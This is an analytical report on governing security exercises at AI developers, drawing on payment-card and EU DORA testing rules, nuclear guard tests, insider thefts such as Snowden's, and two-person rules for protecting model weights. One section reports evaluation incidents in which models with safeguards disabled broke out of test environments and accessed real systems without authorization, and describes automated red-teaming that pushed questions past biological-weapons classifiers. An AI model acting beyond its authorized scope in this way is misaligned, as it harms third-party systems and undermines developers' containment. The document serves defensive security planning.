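PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, requires a company to test its defences from inside its network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade (WithPCI, *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*). The tester may be an employee or an outsider but must have "organizational independence", which the requirement does not define. The same rule applies to tests from outside the network (WithPCI, *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*). GuidePoint Security, in *Penetration Testing*, interprets independence to mean that the tester has no influence over how the tested systems are configured. At an AI developer,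 that would rule out most of the administrators who run the cluster.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the most detailed rules. Most financial firms must use independent testers, who may be internal or external, according to Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, a simulated attack on live systems that lasts at least 12 weeks and is based on intelligence about likely attackers. Only the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the public authority may know about the attack, because defenders who knew would be unusually alert.

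Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* lists three conditions for using internal testers in these attacks:

1. The authority has approved their use.
2. The authority has verified that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test.
3. The intelligence provider comes from outside the firm.

The European Commission also requires an internal team to have a lead and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. This presumably stops a firm from hiring outsiders for one test and calling them staff.

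According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, a firm that uses internal testers must also bring in external ones every three tests, and banks that EU law classes as significant may use only external testers. A team with both internal and external testers counts as internal.

| | NIST's options | PCI DSS 11.4.2 and 11.4.3 | DORA's threat-led tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can employees test? | Yes, if impartial | Yes, if organizationally independent | Yes, with approval, but not at significant banks |
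| Must outsiders ever test? | No | No | Every third test, or every test at significant banks |
| Do defenders know? | The organisation decides | Not specified | No |
| Who oversees the test? | The official who authorizes the system approves the plan | Not specified | The public authority, throughout |

DORA normally requires a test every three years, so a firm that relies on internal testers may face outsiders only once every nine years. That is far too slow for a training cluster that changes every few months. An AI developer could have a team outside the infrastructure department run frequent exercises, and could hire external testers at least once a year. External testers also create an insider risk, because they leave knowing where the defences are weak.

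DORA also allows the control team to give a "leg-up" to testers who cannot get past a control in the time available. A leg-up is information or access that lets them attempt the next step. The test plan sets out possible leg-ups in advance, and both the control team and the authority's test managers must approve any addition. At the end, the testers must remove their tools, securely delete any passwords they obtained and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. This lets an exercise continue without giving anyone a standing exemption. The final report should list every leg-up, because getting past a control with one is not evidence that the control would have failed.

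### Guards who had seen the plan

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors viewed the simulations themselves and found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the test results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

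A rough calculation shows why the manager was right to be suspicious. Suppose guards win half of such attacks without seeing the plan and 95% after seeing it. Uninformed guards would win all four about 6% of the time, and informed guards about 81%. If the manager had put the chance of a leak at 10%, four wins should have raised it to about 59%.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced less prepared guards with better-prepared ones and kept extra armed guards on standby. They also said some guards had put tape or mud over the sensors that register simulated gunshots. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the target and the number of attackers about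 three weeks ahead. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and the two employees named by witnesses denied passing on test information.

Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the guards, also helped plan the tests. The Inspector General recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should do both, and that it add safeguards against leaks and take the findings into account when setting Wackenhut's fee. The officials responsible for the site agreed. Wackenhut said it had already changed its procedures to deal with the stand-by guards, so that each exercise now began with guards wherever they happened to be.

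Another test was compromised nine years after the tainted one. After three peace activists broke into Y-12 in July 2012, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge and skills, but the guards had the test in advance. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined how they got it. The government had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The email had not specifically told the recipient to keep the test secret.

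Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading identifying the document as a test key. Oak Ridge Today reported that the Inspector General found this "not to be credible", and the department had to postpone and rewrite the test. The guard company, formerly Wackenhut, later lost its contract at Y-12, though the July break-in may have been a bigger reason for that.

No guard needed special permissions to do any of this, so Y-12 is poor evidence about what privileged administrators would do as attackers. It does show that an exercise plan can easily reach the people it is meant to surprise. At an AI developer, the defenders may include administrators who can read the calendars and messages the control team uses for planning, so the control team should keep its plans on a system the defenders do not run.

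### One company on both sides

Wackenhut was also at the centre of a dispute about commercial nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the plants' guards with mock attacks, and plants had often used their own guards or local police as the attackers. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired Wackenhut to supply trained attackers for plants around the country, about half of which Wackenhut already guarded.

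The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and some members of Congress objected that the company would often be attacking its own employees. If the attackers won, they would embarrass their employer and might cost it a contract. Critics could also point to the Y-12 report, which had come out months earlier. The NRC replied that it designed and judged the exercises itself. The attacking force also had different managers from the guards, and nobody could take part in an attack on the plant where they normally worked. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence these exercises, but let it decide what was necessary.

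The critics had identified an incentive for the attackers to go easy on the guards, but not an exercise in which they had done so. The arrangement also had a benefit, because a trained force was probably a harder test than a plant's off-duty guards. But an independent judge solves only part of the problem, since it can be hard to tell whether the guards won because they defended well or because the attackers held back. If a different company had carried out some of the attacks, the NRC could have compared the results.

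The mock attackers had no authority over the fences or alarms they faced. An administrator who attacks a control that he also runs has a worse conflict of interest, because he can fix a weakness just before the exercise and undo the fix afterwards. The judge should therefore compare the control's settings during the exercise with those from the weeks before and after.

### A thief on the response team

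Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, and had administrator access to its cloud systems. In December 2020 he used that access to copy gigabytes of confidential data, and he shortened how long the company kept some of its logs. After colleagues discovered the intrusion, he worked on the team that responded to it. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth nearly $2 million, which Ubiquiti refused to pay.

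A brief internet outage had exposed Sharp's home connection during the theft, and the FBI searched his house in March 2021. He then posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that Ubiquiti had played down the breach. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison that May.

Before his sentencing, Sharp claimed that the theft had been an unsanctioned security drill that left the company safer. The judge rejected this claim, which was implausible because Sharp had demanded a ransom. It would have been harder to dismiss if he had held a standing exemption to test Ubiquiti's defences and had stopped after copying the data. A developer can prevent this ambiguity by recording each exercise's targets and dates in advance, somewhere the testers cannot edit. It can then treat anything outside that record as suspected theft, even if a tester did it.

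Sharp's case shows that one administrator could take data, weaken the evidence and then join the response. He was not running an exercise, so it does not show how often exercise administrators abuse their position. Before choosing responders, a developer should check who had access to the affected systems. If every qualified employee had access, it needs a responder from outside the company.

### Testers in an Iowa jail

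Soon after midnight on 11 September 2019, sheriff's deputies responded to an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security. The men showed the deputies a letter of authorization with the phone numbers of state officials, but the sheriff arrested them. The courthouse belonged to the county, and he did not accept that the state could authorize anyone to break into it.

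Both men spent the night in jail and faced burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020. Coalfire and the court administration acknowledged that they had interpreted their agreement differently. The men later sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

Coalfire's testers were outsiders with no privileged access, so the case concerns who can authorize a test. The state hired them, but the county owned the controls they tested. An AI developer that rents its cluster faces the same problem, because it can authorize a test of its own approval software but not of the cloud provider's doors or host machines. DORA addresses this by requiring suppliers that support a financial firm's critical functions to agree by contract to take part and cooperate fully in the firm's threat-led tests, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the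 EU's legal database.

Defenders also need a reliable way to check a tester's story. A letter from a suspected intruder is weak evidence, because the intruder may have written it and supplied the phone numbers. The control team can instead tell one senior person at each organisation involved about the test, choosing someone the guards already know how to reach. This might have kept two men out of jail, though it makes the test slightly less secret.

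### AI evaluations with safeguards off

AI developers also relax controls to measure how dangerous their models are. Unlike the usual security exercises, these evaluations test a model's abilities rather than the developer's defences, but they involve a similar decision to switch off a protection because the activity is only a test.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and had turned off the classifiers that would normally block it. This was reasonable, because evaluators learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every task. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models, and the isolation failed. It has since tightened its infrastructure settings,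 which has slowed research somewhat, and said it needs stronger protections and monitoring during evaluations.

Anthropic reported three incidents that same month in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's instructions had required the connection to be off, and that the sessions described in Anthropic's later stock-market filing lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluators deliberately gave a model internet access, and it also took unauthorized actions.

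Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Partners must now verify that configuration before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor its actions in real time so they can end a run that exceeds its scope. Anthropic also admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

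Removing one layer of protection can greatly increase the chance of an escape when a test runs many times. Suppose a model's safeguards and its isolation each fail independently in one run out of 100. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is about 10% with both in place and nearly 100% with the safeguards off. These failure rates are invented, but Anthropic says evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times.

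These incidents show that relaxing a control for a test also weakens protection against real misuse. They do not show that exercise administrators are untrustworthy, since neither company's disclosure describes an employee misusing privileged access. If a developer suspends two-party authorization so that a red team can work, one person, even someone outside the red team, can copy the weights until the control is restored. The developer can avoid this by running the exercise on a separate copy of the storage system that holds only dummy files. However, the copy may lack the forgotten accounts and backups that make the real system vulnerable, which complicates any rule barring exercise administrators from bypassing the controls they test.

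## Should administrators who run security exercises be barred from bypassing the controls they test?

Exercise administrators should not be able to bypass a control they are testing on their own. Someone outside the exercise can grant an exception for a named system and a limited time, and everyone involved should be able to stop the test. Searches turned up no source that argues this question directly for AI developers, so this answer is inferred from general security standards and past cases. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, recommends both red teaming and quorum-based access, but its brief does not address whether a red team needs the quorum's approval.

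### Four powers that people call bypass

Administrators who run security exercises should not have a standing exemption, which is a lasting permission to bypass a control. For example, the leader of a red team might have an account that can open any stored checkpoint without a second person's approval. This saves her from filing a request before each exercise, but the account also works on days when there is no exercise and nobody needs it. Developers use exemptions elsewhere with less at stake. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists, among the company's main protections, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its classifiers, but those users only get a model's answers. An exemption on weight storage could lead to the theft of the model itself.

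Switching a control off removes it for everyone, not just the red team, and whoever does it may forget to switch it back on. Nobody should be able to do this alone, and tests rarely require it.

Starting access is an account or machine that the attackers receive so that a test can begin inside the network. It saves them weeks of trying to break in, which makes sense if the developer wants to know what an insider could do. An ordinary researcher's account isn't a bypass, because the attackers still have to get past the approval check, but with an administrator's account on the server that runs the check, they may already be past it. Starting access is acceptable if it doesn't put the attackers past the control under test and if someone other than the administrator running the exercise grants it.

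Many people can safely have the power to stop a test because it doesn't give them access to any files. That power should be separate from the power to call off the defenders, which could let a real thief continue. When someone stops a test, the simulated attackers' accounts should stop working, but the defenders should continue their investigation.

### The case for a bar

An exercise cannot measure a control that the testers bypass. Suppose attackers try ten times to take a decoy file and succeed eight times, but six of those successes used an exempt account. Only four attempts met the approval check, and two of them got through, so the check's estimated failure rate is 50%, not 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%, so the developer learns almost nothing about the check. If all ten attempts had met the check and five had got through, the interval would have been about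 19% to 81%, which is still wide but more informative.

A supporter of exemptions could reply that a real thief would use the exempt account too. This is right if the account existed before the exercise, and the developer has then found a serious weakness. But the developer learns nothing about how the system normally works if it created the account for the exercise.

A drill can also provide cover for a real theft. If an exercise causes 19 of a week's 20 alerts, defenders who know a test is under way may ignore all 20. An administrator who knows the dates and can open the real files could choose that week to copy one. If caught, he could claim, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, that the theft was a drill.

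Barring administrators who run security exercises from bypassing the controls they test limits what they can take, but any employee who hears about a drill could still use it as cover for theft. The developer therefore also has to check each alert against the recorded plan of the exercise.

Exempt accounts also attract other people. The Next Web describes a second failure on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers had not been running. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets programs use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with the biological-weapons classifiers off. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights,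 and the contractors were not running an exercise, but they did find and use a route with weaker controls.

An expiry date reduces this risk. Four two-week exercises a year need the exempt account for 56 days, while a standing exemption lasts all 365. If a thief is equally likely to steal the credential on any day it exists, expiry cuts the chance of theft by about 85%. A patient thief could wait for the next exercise, so the account should also have access only to decoys.

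RAND advises developers to reduce the number of people with access to weights and to have outside red teams simulate attacks. These recommendations conflict if every tester gets lasting access to the real files, but a developer can follow both by giving testers temporary access to decoys. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, but it gives no figures.

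The standards best support the argument that nobody should judge their own work. *Segregation of Duties* (2018), a policy from Hawaii's state technology office (ETS), requires different individuals or groups to handle system testing and production. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4*, which reproduces NIST guidance, also assigns testing and system management to different people. In both documents, "testing" probably means checking software before release, so they offer only an analogy for barring exercise administrators from bypassing the controls they test.

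This argument also doesn't require a bar on bypassing controls. An independent judge can assess the result even if the attackers had special access, provided the judge knows about that access. Such a judge may be hard to find at the highest security levels, where few outsiders can enter. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities. The draft lists whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance as an open question.

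### The case against a bar

Tests can damage live training runs. A red team might overload a storage server and stop a job that uses thousands of processors, and an administrator who can override the controls may be able to rescue it. If 10,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, six lost hours cost $120,000. That is a good reason to let people stop a test quickly, but not to let them read the weights, because an administrator can restart a job without opening its checkpoint.

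Testing on a separate copy of the system avoids most of this danger. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap update describes prototype environments in which the company ran workloads under extreme security practices to measure the effect on productivity. A developer could use similar environments for security exercises. Anthropic did not focus on physical security in its prototype, so a theft exercise there would do little to test physical controls, such as those on doors and drives. A developer still needs to run some tests on the live system, because it may contain forgotten accounts that the copy lacks.

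Expertise is also scarce. Perhaps only three people understand a developer's key system, and all three run it. A red team without them might spend most of a two-week exercise learning the software. However, the team needs their knowledge more than their accounts. One of them can brief the red team and answer questions without taking part. That person may hold something back, so the team should also read the code and old fault reports.

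Outside specialists can also provide expertise, but they need access too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, aims to make outside evaluation of models secure enough to go ahead. Evaluating a model requires different access from attacking its storage, but in both cases the developer has to decide how far to trust people who will leave with what they have learned.

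Automated testing may eventually ease the shortage. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company compared an automated red-teaming system with entrants in its bug bounties, which pay for reports of weaknesses. Both tried to get the same eight questions past three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. This is weak evidence about weight security, because finding words that get past a classifier is very different from finding a flaw in storage permissions. Anthropic also has unreleased models try to escape its isolation software, which is closer to what a weight-theft exercise needs.

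A bar is harder to reconcile with realistic testing, because a total bar could exclude the most powerful administrators from every exercise. If every exercise starts from a researcher's account, the developer will never learn what its identity administrator could do, even though he is one of the most dangerous potential insiders.

During an exercise, an administrator should be allowed to use the powers he normally has, but only against decoys and with someone watching. He should not receive extra powers. If he can normally add someone to the list of approvers by himself, the exercise should let him do it, because the developer needs to know that its two-person rule depends on him.

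Thiergart and colleagues propose a comparable rule for buildings. People without the highest internal clearance may enter the most secure areas only if someone with that clearance escorts them the whole time, and the facility logs everything they do. Watching a technician walk through a data centre is easier than following an administrator's commands as he types them, so the observer may need software that holds each command until she has read it.

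Real emergencies also happen during drills. In the earlier example of five people sharing an emergency account, a quorum of two was available at night 91% of the time. If the developer removes two of the five because they are working on the exercise, the figure falls to 65%.

It could instead let those two keep their shares of the credential and require at least one of the people using it to come from outside the exercise. The account would then be available 89% of the time. Emergencies therefore justify letting exercise administrators help with a repair, but not letting them override a control alone.

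### Three possible rules

Under a total bar, nobody working on an exercise may have the power to bypass the tested control until the exercise ends. A less strict rule lets them bypass it only if someone outside the exercise grants an exception. The exception covers a named system for a fixed period, and any use of it goes into a log that the exercise staff cannot edit. The most permissive rule lets administrators keep their usual powers if they declare them in advance and explain in a later review how they used them.

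| Situation | Total bar | Bar on acting alone | Disclosure and later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-person infrastructure team | Leaves too few people to run the cluster, unless outsiders do the testing | Works if someone from another department grants exceptions | Easy to run, but the reviewer is a close colleague |
| An unannounced drill | There is no exception to reveal the drill, but the attackers may never reach the control | The exception may alert the defenders | Administrators have to declare their powers without the defenders finding out |
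| A test of the approval system | Excludes the administrators who run it | Exceptions need a separate approval route | The attackers may be able to alter the evidence |
| A real attack during the drill | There is no exempt account to steal, but some experts cannot help | A stolen exercise account opens only what the exception covers | A stolen administrator's account keeps all its powers |

If two people on the ten-person team plan the exercise, two attack and one judges, the other five have to run the cluster and defend it day and night. Hiring outside attackers and an outside judge would leave eight for that work. If the developer cannot afford outsiders, a bar on acting alone is more practical, because the exercise staff can return to their normal work between tests. The head of the legal department could check the names and dates on exceptions and sign them, but may not notice that a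 permission allows more than its description says, so an engineer outside the exercise should check it first.

An unannounced drill creates a conflict between secrecy and oversight. The defenders read the logs, so they may expect an attack if they see an unusual permission granted the day before. The control team can reduce this risk by creating the attackers' account several weeks earlier, along with those of new employees. But the people reviewing the logs won't know what the account is for until the drill ends, so it should have only permissions that a new researcher normally receives. If the attackers later need more, a director can approve it and keep the reason sealed until the drill ends.

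During a test of the approval system, attackers who learn to forge approvals could approve their own exceptions, and the log would show them as valid. Two people outside the exercise should therefore sign all exceptions for such a test on paper and keep the list where the approval system cannot change it. The watcher can then check every permission the attackers use against that list.

Disclosure with later review is clearly inadequate in a real attack, because if a thief copies the weights through an exercise administrator's stolen account, reviewers can only explain the loss afterward. Under either of the other rules, any alert about a real weight file is outside the exercise and requires an immediate response. The attack should also end the drill and cancel every exception. Administrators who were working on the exercise can join the response once someone outside the exercise has checked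 what their accounts did.

Suppose, for illustration, that six people run exercises and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is about 5.9%, and under disclosure that person could act alone. Now suppose they need an exception from someone outside the group, who has a 1% chance of being an accomplice and otherwise approves 30% of bad requests. The chance of a theft falls to about 1.8%, assuming one attempt and exceptions that can reach real weights. A total bar removes this route. If exceptions reach only decoys, a bar on acting alone is nearly as safe as a total bar.

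The best general rule therefore seems to be to bar administrators from bypassing controls alone, and to ban outright both standing exemptions and any exception that reaches real weights. Disclosure is enough for minor powers, such as restarting a test server. This rule depends on the person who grants exceptions being willing to refuse them. If the developer finds that this person approves nearly everything, it should bar all bypasses and hire outside testers.

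### An exercise with decoy weights

Suppose a developer wants to test whether someone with a researcher's account could copy a finished 2 TB model without proper approval. The exercise will run for two weeks on the live archive. The developer divides the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Limit on that person |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize the exercise | A director and the head of security, with the cloud provider's written agreement | Neither has an account in the exercise |
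| Plan it | An exercise lead | Cannot grant access |
| Grant access | An identity administrator, with a second approver from another team | Neither attacks nor judges |
| Attack | Two outside testers | May use only the accounts and machines on the list |
| Watch | A security engineer on the control team | Can read the logs but not edit them |
| Stop the test | Anyone in this table | Cannot call off the defenders |
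| Judge the result | An engineer from outside the infrastructure department | Does not run any tested control |
| Confirm that access has ended | An internal auditor | Neither granted nor used any access |

The lead first writes a short plan that names the decoys, the dates, the starting account and everything the testers must leave alone. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to phrase such limits as instructions, because a model told it has no internet access may misunderstand what is happening when it finds that it does. For human testers, too, it is sensible to write "do not open files outside this folder" rather than "you cannot open files outside this folder", because the instruction still applies if a permissions error makes the statement false.

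A storage administrator places decoy weights in the archive, made of 2 TB of random numbers in the same format as real weights. Because he has to know about the decoys, he joins the control team and takes no part in the defence. The decoys require the same approvals as a real model but have a separate encryption key, so nothing the testers receive can unlock the real weights.

Each decoy needs an ordinary-looking name that no real model or folder uses. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder for the model to tell what was in scope. Many of RAND's experts doubted that fake weights would catch thieves, but in an exercise the developer only needs a target it can safely lose.

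Before the attack, a member of the control team obtains a genuine approval, copies a small part of the decoy and deletes the copy. Anthropic recommends a similar check for AI evaluations, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it and may leave the permitted scope. Human testers under pressure to produce a result might do the same. The control team also tests the stop procedure to make sure it both closes open sessions and blocks new ones.

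The identity administrator gives the testers a researcher's account as starting access, and it expires at the end of the second week. The account has no exemptions, and the approval software handles its requests like any others.

On Tuesday the testers ask for access to the decoy without naming a fault report, so the approver refuses. The refusal should alert the security team, but no alert arrives, so the exercise has found one weakness. On Thursday the testers ask again, and a different approver grants the account four hours of access without checking the reason.

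The archive's outgoing connection carries 10 MB per second, so the testers could copy 144 GB, about 7% of the model, in four hours. After two and a half hours, when they have copied 90 GB, a defender notices the transfer and suspends the account. That is less than the 200 GB considered dangerous under RAND's one-tenth assumption, but three such sessions would exceed that amount.

The testers ask the lead to switch off the limit on outgoing data so they can go on to test a second alarm. She refuses, because that would also remove the limit for the real weights. The director and the head of security instead approve a leg-up, a machine beyond the limit that already holds part of the decoy. The identity administrator and the second approver give the testers access to it for one day. The second alarm works, and the judge records that the testers needed help to reach it.

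The following Monday, an alert shows an unfamiliar account reading a real checkpoint. The watcher cannot find the account in the plan, so she stops the exercise, and the testers' access ends at once. The defenders, who still don't know about the drill, investigate the alert as they would any other and find that an engineer has pointed a job at the wrong folder. The developer has lost a day of testing, which is much better than having to guess whether a theft is real.

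After the exercise, the judge reports separately on each control. The approval check failed in one of two attempts, the alert that should follow a refusal failed, and a defender stopped the transfer before a tenth of the file had been sent. Two requests are far too few to estimate how often approvers make mistakes, so the developer should repeat the approval test with more requests. The people who run the controls can correct factual errors in the report but cannot change its conclusions.

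The auditor then checks that all access has ended. She compares permissions from before and after the exercise, because the lead's list may be incomplete. She also tries every credential, looks for open sessions and searches the developer's machines for copies of the decoy. The testers return or erase their copies. She cannot be certain that they kept nothing, which is another reason to use random numbers for the decoy.

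She finds that the developer added seven permissions and removed only six of them. The seventh is a network rule that someone opened for the leg-up machine and forgot to close. After the network team removes it, she tests the connection herself. She checks again a month later, in case a restored backup has brought any of the seven back.

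## Which divisions of power from nuclear, intelligence and financial work carry over?

When Anthropic argued for two-party control in 2023, it cited vaults that open only with two people's keys, and shared review in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Nuclear forces, intelligence agencies and banks have long divided power in this way, and official inquiries have examined several of their failures. The intelligence cases are the least encouraging of the three, but they are also the closest match to model weights, because secrets and weights can be copied without leaving a gap that someone can find, as a missing warhead or payment would.

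### Two people who can each catch the other

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The rule aims to stop a lone person from doing anything wrong or unauthorized to a weapon, by mistake or on purpose. It works as follows:

1. The unit marks out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.
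2. Both people must hold a reliability certification, have completed the training and have an assignment to that task. Each must also be able to spot a wrong act promptly.
3. They keep to the rule until authorized staff relieve them or they have secured the weapon.
4. If one of them does something wrong, the other must stop it immediately and report it.

The second person is more than a witness only if they can recognize a wrong act. A guard who has never seen the inside of a missile could watch a technician all day without noticing sabotage. Missile silos also use hardware to require a second person. The two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

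The Air Force also restricts who can form a two-person team. Two people with only interim certification cannot work as a team, and the staff who control entry to a zone cannot team up with anyone inside it. An AI developer could similarly bar two new administrators from approving each other's work, and bar whoever grants entry to a data hall from acting as the second person there.

The Air Force requires staff to report a violation whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. This definition would work well for model weights. Suppose a repair leaves one engineer with access to both an encrypted model and its key for 40 minutes. A developer that looks only for thefts would find nothing wrong, but under the Air Force's definition it would have an incident to investigate. Software could check for such overlaps every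 hour by listing each account that can read the weights without a second person, or can give itself permission to do so, and the developer could then remove that access before anyone used it.

Units may depart from the two-person rule only if a weapon's safety rules specifically allow it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. This official rule closely parallels the ban on exercise administrators bypassing controls alone. Alert exercises do postpone one check, the inspection of the seals on an aircraft, until the exercise is over.

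Those seals leave visible evidence if someone opens a cover or moves a switch. Only a two-person team may install one, and people who do not install seals must keep the unused ones. A developer can seal server racks, drives and spare ports in the same way, but not a weight file, because reading the file leaves it unchanged and the only trace is in the log.

There are no public figures on how many wrongful acts the two-person rule has prevented. US Air Force doctrine lists it alongside coded locks on the weapons and personnel monitoring, so its separate effect would be hard to measure. The two-person rule doesn't prevent shared carelessness. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36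 hours.

The main drawback of a two-person rule is the number of staff it requires. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A two-person post takes more than eight, before holidays and sickness. A developer could manage this for repairs inside a data hall and adopt the rule there almost unchanged. The rule is much less practical for ordinary use of the weights. If researchers start 2,000 jobs a day and a qualified colleague spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people.

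### What Snowden's administrator account allowed

Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents from its networks.

None of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. In July 2012 he began copying internal web pages in bulk using download tools that the NSA provided for administrators' legitimate work. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. The committee says he also obtained several co-workers' credentials by misleading them, though he has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues.

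A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the volume of his copying set off no alerts either. After he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk lacked the type of computer he had been using, so he had to drive twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to take files off the network.

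The committee is a source hostile to Snowden. Its staff relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers, and did not interview him or them. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently reject the committee's conclusions. Much of that dispute concerns his motives and honesty, which matter less here than what his user account allowed him to do.

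An AI developer's storage administrators are in a similar position, because they routinely move large files. If a testing service loads a 2 TB checkpoint 50 times a day, it moves 100 TB inside the cluster, and a thief who copied 200 GB would add only 0.2%. Alerts based on volume are therefore nearly useless inside a busy cluster, though they can work at its edge, where much less data should pass.

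Snowden's job did not justify taking files off the network. The committee concluded that some relatively simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have detected malicious use of the downloading tools, disabled removable media for staff who did not need it, and required two people for any transfer to such media. That seems right for the last two changes, since every stolen file had to be copied to removable media. But if the committee is also right about the borrowed credentials, Snowden might have talked a colleague into helping with a transfer.

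### The NSA's rule, three years later

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators had similar access in certain parts of the network. Most were contractors, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. A month later, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013), he said the agency had developed a rule requiring two administrators to work simultaneously to reach key information. The House committee directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its top tier of administrators and some of the tier below.

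The rule was part of a programme of 40 security improvements. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited the seven that dealt most directly with privileged access, and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had effectively implemented two, partly implemented two and failed to effectively implement three.

One of the partly implemented measures was two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The auditors visited four sites and found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of them, so a team that had entered the room had open access to it.

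The NSA had also promised to reduce the number of people with privileged access. Before the leak, it did not know how many there were. Officials had counted them in a manual spreadsheet that they no longer had, and the list of staff allowed to transfer data to removable media was corrupted. The agency made those staff reapply and withdrew privileged access from some other users until they justified it. It then treated the new totals as a reduction, although it could not document the old ones. Both groups continued to grow afterwards.

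The agency replied that it had acted under great urgency and that no single measure could remove the risk. Both points are fair, and the auditors agreed that it had reduced some risks. Large parts of the audit are secret, and the published parts do not show whether making administrators work in pairs caught anything. The audit is better evidence of how the controls were implemented than of whether they worked. It shows that a large organisation can report a control as finished when it is half built, even with orders from Congress, an urgent reason and three years to do the work. An AI developer should therefore count its privileged accounts before it announces that it has reduced them, and send someone to check that the server racks are locked.

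### The CIA's development network

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016. The agency did not notice the theft for about a year, and the task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead of publishing it.

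The tools were on a network for software developers. Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The network did not monitor what users did. It was still accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time, because the CIA had concentrated its safeguards on its main office network and let the teams that ran specialised systems largely police themselves. A research cluster could easily end up in the same position, with strict rules for email and weak ones for the machines that hold the model.

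Because it lacked good records, the task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

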